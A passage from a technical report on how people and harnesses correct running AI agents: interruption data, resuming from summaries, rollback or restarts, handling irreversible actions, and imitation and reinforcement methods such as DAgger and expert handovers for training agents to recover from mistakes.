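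If the text collapses, the harness should turn off the steering, remove the damaged passage from the context, and rebuild the cache from the remaining text without steering. Any files the agent changed in the meantime also need checking.

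## Interrupting a running agent, and choosing what it continues from

Most people who correct an agent can't directly edit its reasoning or activations. They stop it, type a message and let it continue. Either they or the harness must then choose what it continues from: the full history so far, a summary, an earlier state of the files or a blank start. That choice determines how much of the old mistake is still present when the agent resumes.

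### How often people interrupt, and why

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides field data on how often users interrupt Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users, with around ten sessions of experience, interrupted it in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops.) Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They may interrupt more often simply because they no longer check every action beforehand.

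Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Users changed the requirements in only 5%.

Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These figures don't show whether interruptions help, because Anthropic does not compare interrupted work with similar uninterrupted work.

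### Changing the request during a web task

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested this with InterruptBench, a benchmark of 165 tasks on working copies of five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. A language model rewrote each request as an incomplete or mistaken first version plus a follow-up message. The follow-up can be an *addition* that supplies a missing detail, a *revision* that corrects a wrong one, or a *retraction* that drops a condition the user doesn't need after all.

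The message arrived 60% of the way through the task, as estimated from the length of a run on the first version alone. The agent kept its full history, and the website stayed as it was. For comparison, the researchers ran each agent without the follow-up message but still scored it against the final request. Each pair of figures below gives the number of tasks that succeeded only with the message, then the number that succeeded only without it.

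| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70, 1 | 86, 1 | 41, 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55, 4 | 62, 1 | 29, 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52, 3 | 55, 2 | 38, 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 35, 5 | 41, 1 | 29, 7 |
| Qwen3 | 32, 2 | 42, 0 | 23, 9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 27, 5 | 25, 0 | 21, 10 |

No critic's warning came close to gaining 70 tasks while losing only one. Unlike a warning, the follow-up contains something the task requires, which the comparison run never receives. Without the revisions, Opus succeeded on only 4 of 165 tasks, so there were few successes that the revisions could undo. The *Roseanne* agent already had the right answer when the warning came, and the warning contained no information about the question.

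These results show that agents can use new information partway through a task, but not that interrupting them is harmless. Measuring any harm would require comparing the interrupted agent with one that had the complete request from the start.

Retractions come closest to such a test. The researchers meant every message to change the right answer, but Opus got 50 of the 165 retraction tasks right without the message, so the extra condition often can't have changed the answer. When it did receive the message, Opus failed 6 of those 50 tasks, or 12%. Mistral failed 10 of the 21 it had got right without the message, or 48%. Some of these failures would probably have happened in a rerun without the message too.

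On the map site, the agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University when the user asked it to start from Randyland, a local art museum, instead. In the failed run, the "From" field still held the old starting point, and the agent reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changed the field and recalculated the route before answering.

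Agents that used the message usually did so quickly. After an addition, Opus had succeeded on about 50% of tasks within ten actions and 55% within thirty, so a run that hadn't succeeded after ten actions had about a one-in-ten chance of succeeding in the next twenty.

Zou and colleagues also conclude that smaller models do worse when the message comes late. Their evidence is doubtful because Haiku's scores for the last three of the four positions are identical to DeepSeek's on every website. Moving the message from 20% to 80% of the way through raised Opus's success rate from 47% to 57% but lowered Sonnet's from 47% to 42%, so timing had no consistent effect.

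In another experiment, the missing information was spread over up to three messages. Opus's success rate was 5% with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Mistral's rose only from 3% to 14%. DeepSeek's fell slightly between the second and third messages. The researchers take this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the drop amounts to a single task.

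### The cost of stopping when the task stays the same

An interruption can do harm even if it changes nothing about the task. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tests voice agents that can listen while they speak. When a user interrupted them as they reported their results, the five agents returned to the report 74% of the time on average after a pause, but only 49% after a question. Every agent answered the question, and the system prompt explicitly told them to resume afterwards. They also had trouble tracking how much they had already said. A user who asks a coding agent a quick question partway through a job might similarly have to remind it to finish.

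*ContinuityBench* tests a more serious interruption, in which an agent has to resume a half-finished task from the live environment without its original context. Depending on the condition, the agent gets no account of the earlier work, a structured summary of it, or the summary plus the full list of actions. The paper tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on tasks from three existing benchmarks. Average success fell from 41.7% in uninterrupted runs to 28.0% in interrupted ones. Part of that drop is unsurprising if the 28.0% average includes the runs with no account of the earlier work.

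The summary alone beat the summary plus the full action history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and type of interruption. If the two were equally good, the summary alone would still win at least 11 by chance 24% of the time. So the result doesn't show that summaries are better, but it counts against the assumption that more history always helps. The benchmark's designers saw agents lose track of the conversation, waste effort on recovering, and let the richer context influence them too much.

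### What the agent can continue from

There are five main options after an interruption, and a harness can combine some of them.

| Option | What the agent sees | Environment | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The full history | Unchanged | Old mistakes keep influencing it |
| Continue from a summary | A short account of the work | Unchanged | The summary omits a needed fact or repeats a false one |
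| Roll back | The history up to a checkpoint | Restored to the same point | The fault began before the checkpoint |
| Repair the environment | The full history and a note about the repair | Corrected | The agent goes by its old picture of the files |
| Start again | The corrected request | Reset | Good work is lost, and the new run may fail |

The best option depends on where the mistake is. *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, describes a test that separates the effects of a damaged environment from those of a misleading history. Letta had the small model GPT-4o mini attempt command-line tasks and kept the runs that failed. Stronger models then had to solve the same tasks, starting from the damaged environment it had left.

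The stronger models had solved 26.3% of tasks on average from a clean start on the original benchmark, but they solved 11.2% in recovery. Part of this gap may come from task selection, because Letta removed any task that GPT-4o mini could solve, and those were probably easy.

Scores fell when the agent started from the damaged environment alone, fell further when it also received a summary of the failed run, and fell most when it received the run's full action history. That history came from a failed run by a weaker model, so it contained much more to mislead the agent, and less worth keeping, than the earlier work in *ContinuityBench*, which wasn't necessarily bad.

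Models that do well from a clean start don't always do well in recovery. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score from a clean start, 34.8%, but came third in recovery. GPT-5 came first in recovery, though it solved only 20.2% from a clean start. Anyone who plans to hand failing runs to another model should therefore test that model on failing runs.

These scores are out of date. By mid-2026, the leading agents on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard solved about 83% of a newer version of the tasks from a clean start. We can't tell from the 2025 results how much worse those agents would do in a damaged environment, or whether a bad history would still mislead them.

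### When to delete history

*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) gives a simple model of the case for a clean context. A task takes $T$ tool calls, and one failed call ruins the attempt. Each call fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$ in a clean context, and with a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$ if the context contains a failed attempt. The chances that a new attempt succeeds are then

$$(1-\varepsilon_0)^T \quad \text{and} \quad (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$$

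As an invented example, suppose a task takes 20 calls, and the error rate per call is 2% in a clean context and 4% in one that contains the failed attempt. A retry then succeeds 67% of the time in the clean context and 44% of the time in the other.

In this model, every retry starts the task from the beginning. If someone has already repaired the fault, the agent could also continue from where it stopped, with only $n$ calls left. It would keep the higher error rate but make fewer calls. Starting again with a clean context is better when $(1-\varepsilon_0)^T > (1-\varepsilon_1)^n$, which for small error rates means roughly

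$$\frac{n}{T} > \frac{\varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon_1}$$

With the rates above, starting again is better if more than half the task remains. If the bad history raised the error rate only from 2% to 2.5%, starting again would be better only if more than 80% remained. The rule leaves out the effort of repeating work. It also treats the failed attempt as purely harmful, though the agent might learn something useful from it, such as that a certain package won't install.

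Deleting history helps in the running-sum task, where the next step doesn't depend on older turns. When Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3-12B see only its most recent turns, it stayed accurate for longer when they showed it fewer turns. But deleting history doesn't correct earlier errors, so if the last total is wrong, the model still adds to it.

Asking models to recheck their earlier answers worked less well. It helped Gemma3 models at first, but the checking filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then fell more sharply. Qwen3 models in thinking mode barely improved and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

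A short window would fail in the ledger task, because spotting a repeated code requires the whole list of codes. Agents often depend on old information like this. For example, a user may forbid changes to a folder at the start, and the agent may not need to edit anything there until 200 steps later.

A summary can keep such facts while dropping the reasoning around them. It should probably contain the user's instructions, the steps someone has verified, the current state of the files, and a line about what failed. The agent's explanation of why something failed is riskier to keep, because it may be the mistaken belief that caused the trouble.

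### Going back far enough

Undoing the last action works only if the last action was the mistake. In the study of 95 failed runs by Wang and colleagues, the fault typically entered about 18% of the way through, while the visible symptom came much later, after a further 67% of the run. (Both figures are medians, for the 88 runs in which the researchers could measure them.)

Problems were rarely repaired thoroughly, even when they were noticed. An agent, tool or checker flagged something wrong in 29 of the 95 runs. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another try, though in a few of these nothing had clearly flagged a fault. Four of the responses removed part of the faulty state, and none removed all of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had led it into a loop, so the loop came back in a different form.

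This finding doesn't mean that agents never repair their mistakes, because the sample contains only failed runs. Runs in which the agent fully repaired a mistake would often have succeeded and so been left out. Still, the finding does mean that someone watching a run can't take a new plan as a sign that the fault is gone.

Rollback would not have fixed most of these runs either. Wang and colleagues used Claude to assess the records, without rerunning anything. By its assessment, restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it. The researchers haven't yet checked these assessments against human annotators.

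Rerunning is the only way to find out. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, worked mainly with Magentic-One, a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, instructs several others. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model divides a failed run into attempts, each of which begins with a new plan.
2. In each attempt, it picks the step most likely to be at fault and rewrites the orchestrator's instruction or plan at that point.
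3. The harness restores the state just before that step and continues with the new text, three times.

These replays succeeded 17.6% of the time on two sets of web research tasks, 27.5% on an easier set, and 49.0% on maths problems with a different agent system. Between 29% and 67% of the web results were inconclusive about whether the suspected step was at fault, often because the agent didn't carry out the new instruction. In one case, the agent was told to jump to the bottom of an article but had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and better handling of PDF files, three of the inconclusive cases became solvable.

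In one of the web sets, criticising the final answer instead and letting the agent revise it rescued none of the 26 failed runs. This suggests that where a correction is applied matters. But those runs got at most one extra round, while the edited runs restarted from several places, three times each. The main results also don't include replays without an edit, and some of the repaired runs would presumably have succeeded on a plain rerun.

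*AgentRewind* (2026) tests rollback with a fairer comparison. The experimenters let an agent fail repeatedly, then make two identical copies of its context and files and continue from each. Both agents get the same record of the failure and the same request to work out what went wrong, but only one may return to an earlier point. Any difference in results should then come from the option to go back, rather than from the record or the request.

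When the agent goes back, the harness restores its context and files to the same checkpoint and adds a short note about the failed attempt. The harness also has to account for processes, since a server that the agent started after the checkpoint may still be running.

In *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026), the agent writes a note before rolling back, while it can still see the attempt it is about to abandon. Without a note, an agent that returns to the same state may well make the same choice again.

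Some environments have no checkpoints. For agents that operate a desktop, *Lost in Recovery* (2026) describes a harness that resets the computer and replays the recorded actions up to a chosen step. This works only if the replay reaches the same state as before, which a changed web page could prevent. The replay also repeats every action up to that step, which is harmless for opening a folder but not for placing an order.

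### Starting again, or choosing between two runs

Starting again removes a bad history and a damaged environment, but it throws away runs that would have succeeded. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) estimates what would happen if a judge model decided when an agent should restart. The expected success rate fell by 7 percentage points with GPT-6 Astra as the judge, 4 with GPT-6.1 Sol, and 8 with GPT-5.5. Leaving out one group of tasks reduced these losses to between 1 and 4 points.

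On failing runs, the judges often called for a restart too late or not at all. Restarts also have a disruption rate, like any other correction. On successful runs, the newest judges called for a restart in 8 out of 10 cases, and these restarts lowered the chance of success by an average of 46 points. A fixed rule of restarting at step 10 also lost 7 points.

Another option is to let the agent finish, run it again and keep the better result. Vasudev and colleagues estimated the maximum gain from this on HotPotQA and compared it with the maximum gain from rollback with a perfect critic that intervened only on runs that were going to fail.

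| Agent | Alone | Perfectly targeted rollback | Better of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Choosing afterwards has the higher ceiling for all three agents. The gains are 6.7 to 11.0 points, compared with 4.0 to 7.7 for rollback. (The paper's text puts the gain from choosing at 11 to 17 points, which doesn't match its table.)

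Both ceilings assume perfect judgement, which nobody has. If the two Qwen runs are ordinary uncorrected ones, exactly one of them succeeds on about 22% of tasks, and only there does the choice matter. A judge that picks the successful run with probability $s$ on those tasks gains, in percentage points,

$$22 \times (s - 0.5)$$

A judge that chooses between two finished runs adds 4.4 points if it is right 70% of the time, and would have to be right 85% of the time to match perfectly targeted rollback. A judge that guesses leaves the score unchanged, because neither run was interrupted. The real critic in the same experiment lowered Qwen's score by 2 to 7 points. The main disadvantage of choosing afterwards is that every task takes two complete runs.

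### Actions that can't be undone

Running the agent twice is also unsuitable when its actions have lasting effects, because both runs act before anyone chooses between them. If each run emails the customer, discarding one run doesn't remove its email from the customer's inbox. Choosing afterwards works well for code, since each run can have its own copy of the repository and only the chosen changes need to reach the real one. A harness can hold back emails and payments until someone chooses, but this doesn't work if later steps depend on the customer's reply.

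A related problem with rollback is that restored agents can repeat completed actions, including payments, according to work cited by Wang and colleagues. Ordinary software can send a repeated payment request with the same identifier as the first, so the bank ignores the duplicate. A restored agent writes the request afresh, so an identifier calculated from the wording may not match the original. The harness should therefore keep a record of completed outside actions that survives any rollback, and check new requests against it.

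Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the tool calls agents make through its API are irreversible. If these calls were spread evenly, 55% of runs with 100 calls would contain at least one. But they are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work, so most coding agents may never make one, while agents that answer customers make them often.

### A procedure for choosing

The following order puts the checks that prevent lasting damage first. It is a judgement based on the evidence above and would need testing for any particular agent.

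1. **Pause the agent and list what it has done outside its own workspace.** Rollback can't reach sent messages, payments or deletions without a backup. They need a remedy of their own, such as a refund or a second email, and the agent needs to know about them so that it doesn't repeat them.
2. **Inspect the environment directly.** The agent's account of its files may be part of the mistake. If the files are sound, leave them alone. If they are damaged, restore a checkpoint from before the fault, or repair them and confirm the repair with a test. For a small amount of damage, a repair keeps more of the later work.
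3. **Decide what the history is worth.** If the work so far is sound and the user is only adding or changing a detail, keep all of it. If it mixes useful findings with failed attempts, replace it with a summary. If the run went wrong at the start, or the plan itself is at fault, begin again with a corrected request.
4. **Make the context agree with the environment.** After a repair or a rollback, tell the agent what has changed and what hasn't. If it continues with its full history, have it reread the affected files or page first. This extra look isn't free, since Xiao and colleagues found that it can disrupt agents whose information was already correct, so it makes most sense when something really has changed.
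5. **Say what to do next, and check the first few actions.** They should deal with whatever the correction made out of date, like the "From" field on the map. An agent that agrees with the correction but leaves that field alone hasn't taken it in.

If an operator only suspects that the run is failing, and a second run would have no outside effects, it is usually safer to let the first one finish and start another in a separate copy. If the next action can't be undone, the agent should wait while somebody checks it.

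Suppose an agent is sending reminders for 40 unpaid invoices, and after 12 emails the user notices that it has misread the due dates. Rolling back to the start would erase the agent's memory of those emails, so it might send them again. Continuing with the full history would keep 12 examples of the wrong date in its context. A better choice is to correct the dates in the spreadsheet, then have the agent continue from a summary. The summary would give the right date format, list the 12 customers who need a correction and the 28 who have not received an email, and include an instruction to show the user the first correction and the first new reminder before sending them.

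## Training agents to continue well after a correction

An operator who keeps making the same correction can also retrain the agent. Retraining can make the mistake rarer and prepare the agent for the unusual situations that corrections create. Researchers have mostly measured the first benefit, usually as the share of tasks an agent completes when nobody intervenes.

### Asking the expert about the student's own situations

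Behaviour cloning shows a student only the situations that the expert reached. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") collects advice on the situations that the student reaches. As Ross and colleagues describe it, the method works in rounds:

1. The expert performs the task, and the student trains on the record.
2. The student attempts the task. The expert may choose some of the actions in early rounds, but its share must shrink towards zero.
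3. For every state in the new run, the expert names the action it would have taken there.
4. The developer adds these pairs of states and actions to all the earlier ones and retrains the student on the whole collection.
5. After the last round, the developer keeps the version that does best in a validation test.

In a kart-racing game, each round added one lap of training data, and after 15 rounds the student no longer fell off the track. A student trained only on the expert's laps didn't improve with more laps, because they were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

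A similar failure occurred in Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle. An agent trained to imitate it often ended up pressed against one and had no example of what to do there. Agents trained with DAgger also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert labelled those moments with the action it would take, and later versions learned to get free.

### What the bound covers

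DAgger's guarantee is about the student's error rate in the states that the student itself reaches. Let $\epsilon_i$ be the rate for the student of round $i$. Ross and colleagues treat training as a repeated game in which the student commits to a policy and then finds out how well it does in the states it visited. A *no-regret* learner is one whose average error over many rounds comes close to that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. If that policy's error rate is $\epsilon_{\text{best}}$, then after $N$ rounds

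$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\epsilon_i \le \epsilon_{\text{best}} + \gamma_N$$

where $\gamma_N$, the average regret, shrinks roughly as $1/N$. (If the expert chose some of the actions, there is another term, which also fades.) The lowest of several numbers can't exceed their average, so at least one of the students has an error rate of $\epsilon_{\text{best}} + \gamma_N$ or less in its own states. With $u$ again standing for the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert then takes over, that student satisfies

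$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_{\text{best}} + O(1)$$

once the number of rounds is around $uT$. The last term is a constant that doesn't grow with the length of the task. With 50 steps and $u = 5$, $uT$ is 250 rounds, far more than the kart needed.

The proof assumes a training loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which simple linear models can have but neural networks don't. It also requires an expert who can give a good answer in any state, and enough runs per round to measure the errors accurately. Even then, $\epsilon_{\text{best}}$ may be high if the student is too weak to imitate the expert or lacks information the expert has, and more rounds won't lower it.

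DAgger also changes the policy only between runs. During a run, a person who edits the student's history or undoes its last action can put it in a state that no version of the student would have reached. The bound could cover what happens next only if the training runs contained the same corrections. Mathematically, a monitor that follows a fixed rule can count as part of the environment, just like a website that returns an error message. The student would then practise in corrected states, and the expert would label those too. But the result would hold only for that monitor, because changing its wording or threshold would change the environment.

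### When a person takes control

DAgger asks the expert for labels while the student is partly or wholly in charge. A human driver whose steering wheel affects the car only some of the time, or not at all, gets poor feedback and steers differently than usual. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the person decide when to take over. The student drives until the person judges the situation unsafe. The person then has full control until the car is safe again, and the method adds only these recoveries to the training data.

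In their simulation, a car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Each student began with 10,000 labels from ordinary demonstrations and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger reduced collisions and departures from the road faster than DAgger or more demonstrations did. DAgger's results became erratic in the later rounds, when the student controlled the car more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect the human's labels had got worse, though they didn't test this directly.

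Each takeover starts from trouble that the student got into, so the data cover situations where it needs help. But the person's actions shape the rest of the recovery, including the state in which the student gets control back. If the person notices the student failing after that, they take over again and produce more data, but any failures they miss go unlabeled.

Switching between two controllers can make errors grow, even if each controller works well alone. In an invented example, $x$ and $y$ are a vehicle's errors in position and heading. At each step, the student halves both errors but adds twice the previous $y$ to $x$. The person halves both but adds twice the previous $x$ to $y$. Starting from $(0, 1)$, the student alone produces $(2, 0.5)$, $(2, 0.25)$, $(1.5, 0.125)$ and so on towards zero. If the two take turns, starting with the student, the errors go to $(2, 0.5)$, $(1, 4.25)$,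 $(9, 2.1)$ and $(4.5, 19.1)$, and they keep growing. Kelly and colleagues mention a real case from aviation, in which a pilot's overcorrections make an aircraft oscillate. Long, uninterrupted takeovers reduce the number of switches but don't remove the problem.

People also act on information that the student lacks. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied why robots often do better when they carry out a block of actions without looking again. Blocks helped mainly when the demonstrator relied on memory of earlier events that the robot's short context left out. The usual explanation is that blocks limit compounding errors, but in a simulated furniture-assembly task, reducing those errors with HG-DAgger and similar measures changed the best block length much less than changing the demonstrator did. With a long enough context, the robots that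 reacted most often did best. An equivalent for an agent would be a correction based on a phone call that isn't in its context. A student trained on such corrections can copy the change without being able to learn when to make it.

### Small corrections and abrupt takeovers

When a person takes hold of a robot that is pressing on something, the force changes suddenly, and the actions recorded in that moment may be ones nobody intended. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) keeps the robot's policy running while a person pushes gently on a handle, and adds the push to the robot's own movement. The person can feel which way the policy is moving the robot, and the design makes it hard to push the robot far from its usual path.

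Xu and colleagues collected 50 corrected episodes for each of two tasks, standing books up on a shelf and fitting a belt around two pulleys. The success rate improved by more than 50%, and the system also beat ordinary retraining and fine-tuning. The system also includes a force sensor and a second network, so the gain can't all be attributed to the small corrections, though they report that both the force data and the small corrections were crucial. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) has the same aim but blends the human's path smoothly into the robot's.

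In Xu and colleagues' system, the second network learns only what to add to the original policy's action. If it trained only on moments when a person pushed, it would not learn to leave good movements alone, so the team also trained it on uncorrected stretches, where its target output was zero. In a few episodes, the person held the handle throughout, and the whole episode counted as a correction even where the push was tiny or absent.

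*I3L* (2026) describes a similar network for mobile robots. Half of its training samples come from corrections, 30% from demonstrations and 20% from the robot's unaided work, and the target is zero for everything except the corrections. *I3L* leaves out the moments just before a person steps in. This seems wise, because the robot may already be going wrong by then, and a target of zero would teach the network that nothing was wrong. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) instead uses such moments as examples to train a gate that learns when a correction is needed.

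People can't physically push a language-model agent to correct it, as they can a robot. The nearest equivalent is probably a message that changes one detail and leaves the rest of the plan in place, but nobody has shown that the robotics results carry over.

### Letting an expert finish the run

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts DAgger to coding agents. A student model starts fixing a software bug. At a random turn, up to the thirtieth, the harness swaps in a stronger expert model, which continues from the student's history and finishes the task. The expert isn't told that another model wrote the earlier turns. If the final code passes the tests, the run becomes training data. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to find the bug before the expert found it, fixed it and tested the repair.

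Following the expert to the end lets the tests show whether its advice worked, which DAgger's single labels don't allow. But the method loses DAgger's guarantee, because most of the states after the switch result from the expert's actions.

The larger student was a Qwen2.5 coding model with 32 billion parameters that had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the expert. The table shows how many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified the student solved after further training.

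| Further training | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 full expert runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 handover runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 handover runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| The same mixture, without a filter for repetitive runs | 36.4% |
| The same mixture, also imitating the student's turns | 31.8% |

With about the same amount of data, replacing half of the expert's runs with handovers added 4.6 points, which is encouraging but only about one and a half times the margin expected from chance. The last row shows a much clearer effect. Training lost nearly all of its benefit when Lauffer and colleagues removed the *mask* they ordinarily applied to the student's turns. The mask let the model read those turns as context without rewarding it for reproducing them.

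The most likely reason is that a test of the final code gives every turn credit for the result. If the student rereads files for 29 turns and the expert then rescues the run, the unmasked student learns to imitate the 29 wasted turns as well as the rescue. This can't be the whole explanation, because training on runs the student had completed successfully by itself also made the 32-billion-parameter model much worse. But those runs may have contained many poor steps too, since a run can pass the tests even if the student repeats steps without making progress.

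The filter results support the same conclusion. The filter removed runs in which the agent took an identical action three times in a row or issued at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. Only 3.6% of the larger model's samples met either condition. With a smaller student, 8.5% did, and keeping those runs cut its score on SWE-bench Lite from 17% to 11%. Masking made no difference to the smaller student.

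Lauffer and colleagues also conclude that the student learns more from later handovers. With equal numbers of handovers in each case, the student solved 31% of tasks after training on early ones, 32.4% after middle ones and 32.6% after late ones. The highest and lowest results differ by only eight tasks out of 500, and the student solved 31.2% before any of this training, so the comparison doesn't establish when the expert should step in.

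These student models learned to continue after the kinds of mistakes they make themselves, which is part of what an agent must do after a correction. But neither their training histories nor the tests of the finished models included any corrections.

### Mixing the teacher and student turn by turn

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. At each turn, the teacher acts with probability $\beta$, which falls during training, and otherwise the student acts. The teacher also supplies its preferred action at every turn, whoever acts. The student's bad turns don't need to be masked, because the training target at each one is the teacher's preferred action. In a second version, the student acts alone up to some turn and the teacher finishes the task. The student's part grows longer as training goes on.

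They compared both versions with *on-policy distillation*. In that method, the student completes the whole run, and the teacher then scores each token that the student wrote. The penalty for token $a$ in context $s$ is

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a \mid s)}$$

so the student learns to avoid tokens that it finds much more likely than the teacher does. This gives detailed feedback on the student's own states, but the teacher has to reveal its token probabilities, which the makers of closed models usually don't allow.

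The students were two Qwen3 models, and the teacher was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion parameters. Most methods used the same 2,338 software tasks for training. Each figure is the share of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks that a student solved after training.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
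| Imitating the teacher's own runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixture | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The mixture beat distillation by 3.9 and 3.6 points, or about 18 tasks each time. Either gap alone could be due to chance, but two gaps in the same direction are stronger evidence than one. The reinforcement-learning row is not a fair comparison, because that method used only 293 tasks.

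Li and colleagues also let the smaller students work alone and measured how far their token probabilities were from the teacher's. When students were trained to imitate the teacher's runs, the average distance fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. When they were trained on the mixture, it stayed near 0.10. The later rise would be expected if the imitators gradually specialised in situations they seldom reached by themselves.

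### When the teacher gives bad advice

A student's history can be unfamiliar to the teacher, much as the expert's situations are to the student. Because the teacher is also a language model, it may continue a pattern of errors or accept a false conclusion that is already in its context. In Letta's recovery test, strong models did worst when they inherited the full record of a weaker model's failed run, which suggests that this can happen.

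In distillation, this could weaken the feedback just when the student most needs to change course. In an invented example, a student has opened the same file three times and gives a probability of 0.6 to opening it again. A teacher unaffected by the repetition would give that action 0.1, and the penalty would be $\log(0.6/0.1)$, or 1.8. But a teacher that has read the three repetitions may give it 0.5, which reduces the penalty to 0.18.

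The evidence that this happens in training is indirect. After about 3,000 training samples, Li and colleagues' distilled student solved 13 of 100 tasks, while the mixture-trained student solved 20. They attribute the distilled student's slow start to early runs that had already failed by the time the teacher commented on them. Only about seven of the distilled student's runs (1.5%) ended without submitting any code, and they report that 44.3% of these involved repetitive loops.

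Lauffer and colleagues' handovers suggest that a strong model can often recover from a poor start. Of the tasks that Claude's earlier runs had shown to be solvable, the student alone solved 36%, while runs that Claude took over and finished had a 62.3% success rate. Some of the remaining failures presumably came from the start that Claude inherited, but finding out how many would require fresh runs by Claude on the same tasks.

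Letting the teacher act often in early rounds keeps the histories more familiar to it. Following its advice to the end and testing the result catches advice that does not solve the task. A third safeguard, which neither study tried, would be to ask the teacher twice, once with the student's full history and once with only the task and the current files. If the answers differ, the history may be misleading the teacher. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) makes the general point, for robots, that added corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

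### What students inherit, and what reinforcement learning adds

A teacher model can pass on a weakness that none of its examples show. Li and Goyal trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct mathematical solutions from one of three teachers: AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. AM-Thinking-32B is about as good at mathematics as the other two, but a distraction inserted into its reasoning derails it much more easily. Its students scored about as well as the other students on ordinary problems and on using correct guidance, but after 300 training steps they recovered from distractions significantly less often.

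The training solutions were all correct, so the students must have learned something from how the teacher reasons. Perhaps some teachers restate the question and check their progress more often, which would give a student more chances to recover. Li and Goyal did not isolate the cause, but their finding gives developers a reason to test how well a teacher resists distraction before training a student on its solutions.

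The amount of training data also affects how consistently models recover. When models were trained on 600 or 800 carefully chosen solutions, saved versions with similar benchmark scores varied widely in how well they recovered. A developer who picks the version with the best benchmark score could therefore get a fragile one. Recovery varied much less with 8,000 or more examples.

Reinforcement learning repaired much of the inherited weakness. Li and Goyal started with the students of AM-Thinking-32B at step 400, when ordinary training had stopped helping, and rewarded them for solving mathematics problems correctly. Recovery rose by 15.3 to 28.9 points, which closed the gap with the other teachers' students. Benchmark scores rose by only 5.4 to 7.6 points, so better mathematical ability probably doesn't explain all of the gain in recovery. Success with correct guidance rose by 8.3 to 8.7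 points.

Their explanation is that imitation shows a model only successful reasoning, while reinforcement learning lets it make mistakes and rewards it for recovering. Results from two models in their main test support this. DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B were both trained from R1-Qwen-1.5B with reinforcement learning, and both recovered from distractions much more often than the original model.

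However, these two models were hardly better than the original at using correct guidance in mathematics, and slightly worse at it in coding. Learning to ignore bad insertions doesn't automatically teach a model to use good ones. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee robustness either, since AM-Thinking-32B also had a round of it.

### Learning to revise one's own work

To train a student model to correct itself, one could collect wrong answers, pair each with a good correction and have the student imitate the corrections. The wrong answers have to be the sort that the student gives, which is the problem DAgger addresses. If they come from another model and are mostly slips in arithmetic, a student that misreads questions can become excellent at fixing slips and still miss its own errors. Even the student's own mistakes go out of date, since each round of training changes which ones it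 makes. Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge this about their handover runs, which match the student's behaviour less as it learns from them.

SCoRe, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, grew out of this problem. Its developers found that imitation also tended to teach models to give their best answer first and then change almost nothing. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning instead. The model answers a question, reviews its answer and tries again, so it always works on its own current mistakes. The first stage of training improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. In the next stage, with $r_1$ and $r_2$ equal to 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for the second attempt is

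$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

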